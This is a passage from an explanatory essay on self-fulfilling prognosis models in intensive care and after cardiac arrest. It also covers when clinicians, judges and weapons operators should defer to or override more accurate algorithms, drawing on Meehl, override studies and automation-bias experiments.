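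A falling AUC can likewise mean that a model is helping patients. If doctors use the model to start treating high-risk patients, and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes will become more like everyone else's and the AUC will fall. A hospital would be wrong to scrap the model because of that drop.

A loss of calibration doesn't show whether a model has helped or harmed patients, because any model that changes survival must lose its calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for the fast-growing group when the true figure is now 10%. The model would also be wrong if the group's survival had risen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' survival. If 40% was correct for a group before deployment and is still correct, the group's survival rate hasn't moved.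 Either doctors are treating the group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to the group's survival.

The theorem assumes that the model was well calibrated at the start, and the 100 flagged patients show a further danger when it was not. Their predicted survival rate of 0% was wrong while they were being treated, because 10% would have lived, but it became correct when treatment stopped.

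The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody. But in intensive care, doctors already withdraw support from some patients and not others. The 4% survival rate for patients like A came from a hospital that withdrew support from 90 out of 100. So the theorems show that good scores don't make a model safe, but finding out how often acting on a prediction causes real patients to die takes a different kind of evidence.

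### Coma after cardiac arrest

Much of that evidence concerns patients who remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. The brain has gone without oxygen, and the doctors have to predict whether the patient will wake. They usually use reflex tests, recordings of brain activity, blood tests and scans rather than a single piece of software, but the problem is the same.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 cardiac arrest patients in a single-centre registry in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of the 1,677 who died in hospital, 867 (52%) died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Half of these withdrawals took place within 76 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients who regained consciousness and survived took more than 91 hours to wake.

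The researchers then asked 38 international experts what would have happened if treatment had continued. They reviewed 1,431 deaths, made up of the 867 above and 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. In those 564 cases, doctors might have held back some treatments. Groups of three or four experts saw each patient's records, scans and brain recordings, and each expert separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive.

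| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | Every expert gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The headline finding is that 63.8% of these patients had some chance of recovery, meaning that at least one expert put the chance at 1% or higher. The typical estimate was below 1%.

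It's also unclear how far to trust the experts. They did well on 30 cases of patients who had recovered, which the researchers included without telling them, and never put the chance of recovery below the 25–50% band. But they knew that the other patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides wrong predictions. Without their estimates, we can learn very little from the data. Good outcomes made up 26% of the whole group, and would have made up 86% if every patient whose outcome was uncertain had recovered.

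Elmer, Torres and colleagues made an earlier, more alarming estimate in *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2016). They linked withdrawal within 72 hours to about 2,300 deaths a year in the United States, and calculated that nearly 1,500 of these people might have had a functional recovery. They extrapolated from an association to the whole country, so their estimate would be too high if doctors withdrew support early from patients who were sicker in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

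A more direct approach is to follow patients whose doctors didn't withdraw life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and who stayed on support for at least four weeks. After a year, 33 had a good outcome, ranging from full recovery to moderate disability.

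Single tests in the first week were sometimes seriously wrong. Among patients who later did well, 5 of the 29 whose reflexes doctors had checked showed no pupil or corneal reflexes, and 2 of the 19 with a brain recording had a pattern that doctors regard as highly malignant. But by day 14, none of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable results had a good outcome. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of good outcomes runs from zero to about 21%. Two larger cohorts from South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew support, make the finding more convincing. In both, no patient who recovered had unfavourable results on any recommended pair of tests.

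Goetze and colleagues left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. These patients' results on every test were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment, so there is little sign that the German doctors were giving up on people who could have recovered. Timing may partly explain the difference from Pittsburgh. The German patients died a median of 11 days after their cardiac arrest, and the study enrolled nobody until the third day, so it doesn't cover earlier withdrawals.

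*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* also offers some reassurance, because it found no unexpected late recoveries among patients who left hospital unconscious after doctors had kept them on life support despite poor test results. The danger seems to be greater for patients whose test results are unclear. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients over Time*, another German study, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of such patients. Many patients are in this group, because fewer than a quarter of those who did poorly in Goetze's study had two unfavourable results.

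### The harm of continuing treatment

Clinicians can reply that keeping everyone on support would also harm some patients. Of the 101 patients in Goetze's study, 43 were dead after a year and 25 were alive with serious disabilities. Some of those 25 might never have wanted to live like that. Continuing treatment to check a prediction could therefore cause the outcome that the patient's family and doctors are trying to avoid. Mertens and colleagues say that ethical care may require doctors to act on the prognosis even though doing so prevents anyone from learning whether it was right.

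Elmer and colleagues also accept that a family can properly choose withdrawal when recovery is still possible, for instance because the family doubts the patient would find the resulting life acceptable.

This is a good reason to withdraw support from some patients who might recover, but not to tell their families that recovery is impossible. A family might decide that a 10% chance isn't worth months of intensive care, but they can't make that decision if the doctor has told them the chance is zero. In the ventilator case, B's need for the machine gives the doctor another reason to disconnect A, but she would still have to recognise that she was taking away any chance he had of surviving.

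### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to wait. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* recommends waiting at least 72 hours, because most patients who are going to wake will have done so by then and won't need a prediction. But some take longer. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, 74.3% of the patients who woke late had good neurological function six months after their arrest. That paper warns against applying the 72-hour rule rigidly. Waiting doesn't help a doctor who has only 15 minutes, unless she can keep B alive some other way in the meantime.

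Doctors can also require several tests to agree. If two tests each wrongly predict a poor outcome for 10% of the patients who would recover, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of those patients. If both are wrong for the same reason, such as lingering sedatives, the figure could be close to 10%. Repeating the tests later helps with these shared errors. One patient in Goetze's study had two unfavourable results in the first week, none in the second, and a good outcome.

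Predicting a patient's outcome can be kept separate from deciding whether to withdraw life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest and resuscitation*, the protocol of a trial called TEMP-CARE, assigns the prognosis to an outside physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received and who makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Mertens and colleagues want researchers studying new tests to keep the results from the treating doctors, and to drop a patient from the data if a doctor needs the results for that patient's care. In a review they cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping results from the treating doctors. They also advise against training models on data that existing tests have influenced, and suggest collecting data in countries where withdrawal is rare. Elmer and colleagues caution that even there,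 doctors who expect a patient to die may treat them less intensively.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest building models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment. They regard a trial of the decision policy itself as the best test of whether a model is safe. Researchers would randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare survival rates between the groups. Scales, Golan and colleagues (2016) used a related design in *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest* to test a policy for improving predictions, which hospitals adopted one after another in random order. A trial like this would reveal the harm done by the software that flagged 100 patients as certain to die. Its recorded accuracy would still be 100%, but about 10 in every 100 such patients would survive under doctors who didn't have the software and continued treatment, compared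 with none under doctors who followed it.

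## When should a person defer to a more accurate machine?

Suppose the hospital runs such a trial and finds that its software is better than its doctors at predicting who will survive. The doctor examines A and thinks he has a fair chance, but the software gives him a 4% chance. Deferring means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own because of its source. If the doctor defers, she will believe the 4% because the software produced it.

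### Experts against formulas

The best evidence for deferring comes from a line of research that the American psychologist Paul Meehl made famous with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. In clinical judgement, an expert weighs the information in her head. In actuarial, or mechanical, judgement, a fixed rule combines the information, so the same information always produces the same prediction.

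A very simple rule can be more accurate than a person. In Sarbin's 1943 study, an equation predicted the first-quarter grades of 162 American college students from their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. University counsellors did slightly worse, although they had both figures as well as further test results and an interviewer's impressions. The two figures accounted for 31% of the variation in the students' grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. So the counsellors gave these figures too much weight and got little out of the other information.

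Meehl had about 20 such comparisons to go on. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that the many later ones had overwhelmingly come out the same way. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The two methods did equally well in about half of the studies, and only eight favoured the clinicians. Training and experience made no measurable difference, and clinicians fell further behind when they had interviewed the person.

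When the two tie, accuracy gives a doctor no reason to prefer the formula. But if she wants to back her own judgement against it, she needs a reason beyond her own confidence to think that her case resembles those eight studies. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, generalize the pattern into a "Golden Rule". When a statistical rule and a human expert have the same evidence about a problem of social prediction, the rule is at least as reliable as the expert and typically more so.

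An old objection is that patients are individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport complained that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right, because this one may differ from the others in ways that matter. But someone who has to make a prediction and knows of no such difference will be right more often by predicting that the delinquent will reoffend. Similarly, a patient who will only have one heart operation still has good reason to choose the surgeon with the lower death rate.

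The objection succeeds when somebody does know of a difference. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the person using it knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula takes no account of broken legs, anyone can see the plaster cast, and people in plaster seldom go to the cinema. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear, so they can rarely justify setting a valid formula aside. In the ventilator case, the equivalent might be that a blocked breathing tube caused A's poor readings and a nurse has just cleared it. The doctor's impression that A has some fight left in him wouldn't qualify, because that quality is hard to observe reliably and may have little to do with survival.

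### Replacing one's own judgement

Preemptionism is the position that if the software is more accurate, the doctor should drop her own view altogether rather than combine it with the software's prediction. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski support it with the track-record argument. If an authority reliably does better than you, adopting its answer gives you the best chance of being right, and mixing in your own reasons is likely to make you less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks the argument has even more initial appeal for machines, since some of them outperform experts in narrow domains and don't get tired.

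A military example shows how strong the argument is. A targeting system labels each person it detects as an enemy fighter or a civilian, and recommends "kill" or "spare" accordingly. The two correct answers are equally common. The system is right 95% of the time and its operator 85%, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. Out of 20,000 people, half of them fighters, the results would be:

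| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 16,150 | 2,850 |
| System wrong | 850 | 150 |

Always following the system gives 19,000 right answers, or 95%. If the operator follows her own judgment in a random half of their disagreements, she gets 18,000, or 90%. They disagree about 3,700 people, and she is right about 850 of them, or 23%. She may feel just as sure of herself in the 2,850 cases where she is wrong.

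Her dissent is weak evidence whether or not her mistakes are independent of the system's. If the two never made the same mistake, she would be right in 25% of their disagreements, the highest share possible given their track records. If both work from the same blurred photographs and she makes four out of five of the system's mistakes, the figure falls to about 8%.

So if the two kinds of error are equally bad, she should yield unless she has further evidence. The odds against her are 2,850 to 850, or 3.35 to 1, and the evidence has to favour the override by more than that. Suppose she notices that a camera is out of alignment, and that this happens in 20% of the cases the system gets wrong but only 2% of those it gets right. This favours the override by 10 to 1 and raises her chance of being right from 23% to about 75%. The misaligned camera is a broken leg, but it has to be new evidence.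 If she had already noticed it when she formed her opinion, the 85% may already reflect it, and she would be counting it twice.

Lange rejects preemptionism despite the track-record argument. Authorities don't know everything, and people may assume that an impressive machine has already considered whatever they know. A human expert facing a question beyond her competence might hesitate or contradict herself, but a machine can give a wrong answer with no such sign. If the machine gives no reasons for its answer, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons is left with none.

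He prefers a total-evidence view, on which the machine's output is one reason among others, though a heavy one. The person defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
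- **Novel evidence:** the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The doctor has reason not to defer on at least two of these. The software has been validated at most for predicting survival, not for establishing that only two courses of action exist. The machine in the operating theatre is novel evidence if she knows about it. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his requirements for authority, though some narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close.

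The condition about novel evidence is the hardest to apply. A hospital can check for bias or a domain mismatch before the emergency, but only the doctor on the spot can say what she has noticed. Meehl's warning applies here, because almost anyone who disagrees with a machine can think of information it didn't use. Lange's condition is that the system plausibly overlooked the evidence, but the doctor also has to judge how strong that evidence is.

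The two views often give the same advice when only accuracy matters. The operator who weighs everything, including her own 85% record, still follows the system when she has nothing to add. The views differ when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

### When one mistake is worse

Suppose a wrongful killing is *k* times as bad as a wrongful sparing, and let *p* be the chance that a "kill" recommendation is wrong. Following it has an expected cost of *p* × *k*, and overriding it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Overriding is therefore better when:

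*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If *k* is 10, the threshold for overriding a "kill" recommendation is 1/11, or about 9%. An operator who disagrees with that recommendation has a 23% chance of being right, which is above the threshold, so she should override it even though she is probably wrong. If the system recommends "spare" and she would kill, she should defer to it, because overriding is justified only if the recommendation has at least a 91% chance of being wrong. Under this rule, the person is killed only if the operator and the system both favor killing.

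For the same 20,000 people, the policies compare as follows, counting each wrongful sparing as one unit of cost:

| Policy | Wrongful killings | Wrongful sparings | Cost if *k* = 1 | Cost if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Always follow the operator | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 16,500 |
| Kill only if both agree | 75 | 1,925 | 2,000 | 2,675 |

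Requiring the operator and the system to agree before killing doubles the number of mistakes but halves the harm they cause. This seems to me the best argument against giving up one's own judgement, and the track-record argument leaves it out because it is based only on accuracy. Suppose an operator disagrees with the system. If she replaces her opinion with the system's, she is left with its ordinary error rate of 5%, which is below the 9% threshold for killing, so she kills. If she keeps her opinion as evidence, the chance of error is 23%, so she doesn't.

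The result depends on the details. With the shared blurred photographs, her dissent is right only 8% of the time, so she should follow the system even at *k* = 10. Designers can also build the caution into the machine. If it recommended "kill" only in cases so clear that it was wrong 1% of the time, and her own accuracy in those cases was still 85%, her disagreement would raise the chance that the machine was wrong to only 5.4%, so she should again defer. An operator who doesn't know that the designers have already allowed for the harm of a wrongful killing could easily allow for it twice.

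A system's "kill" recommendations are less reliable when targets are rare. If only one person in 100 is a fighter, a system that classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 95% of the time will be wrong in 84% of its "kill" recommendations, because it has so many more civilians to mislabel. An operator needs to know how often such a recommendation is wrong, and can't work that out from the 95% figure alone.

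### How overrides turn out

People don't follow these rules very well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

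When the AI was better than the person at a task, adding the person made results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54), but when the person was better, the two together did better than either alone (+0.46). In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right about 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people about 55%, and people with the AI's advice about 69%. For pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If so, people are worst at judging when to override a machine on tasks where it is better than they are.

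The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the problem as people following AI when it is wrong and discounting it when it is right.

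These scores mostly measure performance without accounting for which errors are worse. The operator who kills only when the system agrees would score 90% against the system's 95%, and an experiment would conclude that she lowered accuracy. So a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that people were wrong to override. They might have cared more about avoiding one kind of mistake.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to distinguish judges who are more lenient than an algorithm from those who are worse at predicting risk. They studied judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicts the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and the judge can override its recommendation. Some judges release more people than others, so Angelova and colleagues compared each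 judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. On this comparison, a judge would do worse for being less able to identify risky defendants, but not for being more lenient.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The estimates involve some extrapolation, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done on release. However, the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and the results held up under several methods.

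The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have, though both groups presumably thought this information justified overriding it. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

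Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct policy on overrides, because the right one depends on who is overriding. A judge can't easily tell whether her own overrides make decisions better or worse, though having worked in law enforcement was associated with worse overrides.

People can also follow a recommendation without believing it. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently by making leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct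 hardly changed. Similarly, a doctor who presses the recommended button because that choice will be easier to defend at an inquiry is complying without deferring, so her agreement is no evidence that the recommendation is right.

### Finding out whether the machine is better

The arithmetic assumes that the operator knows both error rates. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, uses a mathematical model to show why she might never learn them. Their example is a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right, and adjusts her trust in it, only when she performs the biopsy, so she learns nothing about its accuracy from the cases in which she overrules a recommendation to perform one.

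Under some conditions, the decision-maker in the model hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. Under others, she may come to believe that it is better than she is when it isn't. Neither outcome requires a prejudice against machines. The model suggests that some people who override an accurate algorithm may simply lack the evidence that would change their minds. Such overrides are usually attributed to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommends that people keep taking account of the machine's advice, because they learn too little from occasional use.

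That remedy could backfire in the ventilator case. Following the software's recommendation to withdraw hides its mistakes, so a doctor who always defers would never have grounds to stop deferring. The track-record argument therefore needs a record from patients whose treatment didn't depend on the prediction, and a hospital that has followed its software from the first day doesn't have one.

### When such tools belong in high-stakes decisions

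A growing number of specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have reluctantly concluded that a decision tool shouldn't be used for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. They worry that people will stop checking a tool that is right most of the time and miss its mistakes. Approving recommendations without thinking matters much less if the tool is far better than any expert. Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying difficulty in 1983. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, it is odd to ask a human to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept.

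The same specialists see two other possibilities. An obviously unreliable tool can be safe because nobody trusts it too much, and it may still be useful if it has information that people lack, although the specialists urge great caution about this. Or an organisation can divide the task, so that the machine handles the parts at which it is clearly superior and the person leaves those alone and concentrates on the rest. The meta-analyses offer some support for dividing the task. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to show much, but in the 2026 analysis Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the labour went with better results, though they warn that this is a correlation.

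In the ventilator case, the software could estimate survival and search for spare ventilators while the doctor examined the patients and decided what to do. She wouldn't need to second-guess the survival estimates if the hospital had tested them properly.

"Considerably fewer errors" is too crude a standard, though, when some kinds of error are worse than others. The targeting system makes a third as many mistakes as its operator, yet requiring her agreement halves the total harm if wrongful killings are ten times as bad as other mistakes. The standard should compare the total harm from mistakes when the system acts alone with the total when she can veto it.

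Eric Loomis's sentencing judge had consulted software that predicts reoffending. In his case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin expected judges to use their discretion when a risk score didn't fit the other facts about a defendant. Some critics think it is confused to hope that people will correct a tool's predictions. They argue that judges shouldn't second-guess a tool that predicts better than people do, and shouldn't use one that predicts worse.

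This is a good objection to overriding a tool on a hunch, but a tool that is better on average can still be wrong about the man with the broken leg. The bail study also shows that a minority of people can improve on a tool that beats most of their colleagues. If the court made a mistake, it was assuming that discretion would usually help.

### Deferring on moral questions

The choice of *k* is a moral judgment, and the targeting system's 95% record is not evidence about what it should be. Yet every rule for recommending "kill" implies a value of *k*. If the designers set the system to recommend "kill" whenever the person is at least 60% likely to be a fighter, they accept up to a 40% chance of killing a civilian. By the formula above, this makes sense only if a wrongful killing is at most 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful sparing. An operator can defer to the system on the probability and still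 think 1.5 is far too low.

Most people seem to want a human to make moral decisions. Chicago Booth Review's *Do We Trust A.I. to Make the Right Decisions?* (2023) describes experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels, including one in which 700 people read about a health insurer that was considering handing some decisions to an algorithm. The more morally relevant people found those decisions, the more inclined they were to switch insurers. They expected an algorithm to maximise some outcome and ignore values such as fairness. They also disliked humans who decided this way, but still trusted them more than algorithms. Dietvorst advises organisations to consider giving a person the final say in such cases, partly because people will find the decision more acceptable. These findings give reason to expect complaints about a machine's moral decisions, but they don't show that the decisions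 would be worse.

Philosophers discuss the underlying problem as one of moral testimony, which means telling someone that an act is right or wrong. Few people object to relying on a doctor's word about a drug, but it seems stranger for an adult to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so.

David Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people a mistake would harm. Suppose A is the doctor's old teacher, and the doctor knows from experience that she judges badly when she is fond of a patient. A colleague with better judgement tells her that keeping A on the ventilator would be unfair to B. If she insists on working it out for herself, she increases the risk of wronging B for the sake of her own independence, and B might reasonably resent that.

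Alison Hills argues on the other side that people need more than true moral beliefs: they also need to understand why an act is right, so that they can do it for the right reasons, explain it to others and recognise similar cases. A doctor who withdraws A's ventilator only because the software recommended it can give his family no other reason. I find this persuasive as an account of what the doctor lacks, but less so as a reason to ignore better advice. If she has to choose between understanding her decision and making the right one, B has an obvious interest in her making the right one. A may also be owed a decision by someone who appreciates what it means for him, but that is a further question about human control.

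The track-record argument faces a more serious difficulty with machines, because there is no record of whether their moral judgments were right. The hospital can check whether patients with a 4% forecast die, but no later event will show whether it was right to take A's ventilator away. Developers could measure how often the software agrees with an ethics committee, but a score of 95% would only measure agreement, and the software could have learned the committee's mistakes.

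Human advisers have the same problem, but people still find friends whose moral judgement they trust. They notice who gets the clear cases right, who has nothing to gain, and whose objections they later come to share. A machine might pass some of these tests. That could justify giving its moral verdicts some weight, but nobody could quantify its reliability and compare it with the doctor's.

She can also use the machine's help without deferring to it. If the screen showed a reason, for example that A had agreed to intensive care on the understanding that nobody would withdraw it for another patient's sake, she could check whether this was true and decide for herself how much it mattered. Reading the reason would take a few seconds of her 15 minutes.

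Software sometimes presents a moral judgment in words that look like a medical finding, such as "Further treatment of A is futile." If it applies "futile" to any patient whose chance is below 5%, the word depends on someone's choice of threshold. With a threshold of 3%, the software might not call the same patient's treatment futile. A doctor who is willing to defer about A's chances should ask for the number and decide for herself whether the chance is worth pursuing.

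## Do people override a machine that is wrong?

A rule about when to override the hospital's software helps only if the doctor can follow the rule under pressure. She might accept the software's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Researchers have produced both errors in experiments, sometimes with similar people doing similar tasks.

### Random advice about whether to kill

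In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial photographs flashed for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for "enemy" and half with one for "civilian ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to choose from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant chose again and then either fired a missile or withdrew.

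The researchers had programmed the robot to agree in half of the rounds and disagree in the other half, whatever the right answer was, so its opinion gave no information about which answer was right. Its introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes and that the decision belonged to the participant.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
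| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The 41.3% is worse than tossing a coin. Someone who is right 65% of the time and gives in to every disagreement ends up right only 35% of the time, and the second group gave in often enough to come close to that figure.

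The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than its projection on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed their identifications 67.9% of the time with an animated humanoid and 65.1% with a box that displayed its verdict as text.

People who changed their answer to match the robot's weren't necessarily convinced. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 out of 100 before the robot disagreed and 48 after they switched. Those who kept their answers had started at 66. When the robot agreed, people became about 16 points more confident, even though it agreed and disagreed at random.

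Giving in to the robot may have seemed reasonable to the participants. They were unsure of themselves, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than they were. They were wrong to credit it with an ability they had no evidence for. The researchers never told them whether any of their answers were correct, so they couldn't check whether the robot was better.

They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so bad advice to kill swayed them less than bad advice to hold fire.

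The participants were lay people doing a memory test, which Holbrook and colleagues accept is nothing like the way armed forces identify targets. They also say the task wasn't particularly stressful. Since nobody got advice from a human, the experiments can't show whether people give in to a machine more readily than to a colleague.

### Pilots, evacuees and radiologists

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues saw trained professionals do something similar in 1992. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes their study, in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire while an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. The cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Of the pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

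Mosier's group later separated two kinds of error. A pilot makes an error of commission if he shuts down the wrong engine on the machine's advice. He makes an error of omission if he fails to correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows, because no alarm has sounded. The doctor in the ventilator case could make both errors, by pressing "withdraw from A" and never phoning the operating theatre because the screen doesn't suggest it.

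In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot during a staged fire. The robot led each volunteer to a meeting room, and then an alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although the volunteers could have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. They may have assumed it was built for emergencies.

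Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, praises the design but cautions that the figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated.

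### Doctors with chatbots, cadets with labels

Doctors still seem to be misled by AI errors after training in how to evaluate AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

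About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial had no group without AI, so the first group may have done worse partly because it missed out on help, rather than because the advice harmed it. Other evidence suggests that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with incorrect AI advice than they had without any.

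Evidence from working clinics is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment. Also, if the chatbot's assessment matched a doctor's own, her notes would be the same whether she copied it or ignored it.

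Machine advice sometimes has no measurable effect on soldiers' decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Australian officer cadets watched film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets had to shoot if the stranger produced a weapon and hold fire if the stranger produced a camera or a phone. Some clips carried on-screen labels like those from target-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets in the first round, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tried again with 27 others. Accuracy dropped from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

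This doesn't prove that soldiers resist automation bias. Twenty-seven people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, the 20-second clips gave them plenty of time, and half of the labels were deliberately wrong, so ignoring them was sensible. But Holbrook's volunteers followed advice that was no better. The cadets may have acted differently because they could see when a label was wrong, since the camera or rifle was on the screen next to it. Many of them told Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed.

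### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Suppose A's chart records that a nurse has just cleared his blocked breathing tube, so the readings behind the 4% forecast are out of date. The doctor might press "withdraw from A" without opening the chart. Or she might read the chart, realise that the forecast relies on old readings, and press the button anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias.

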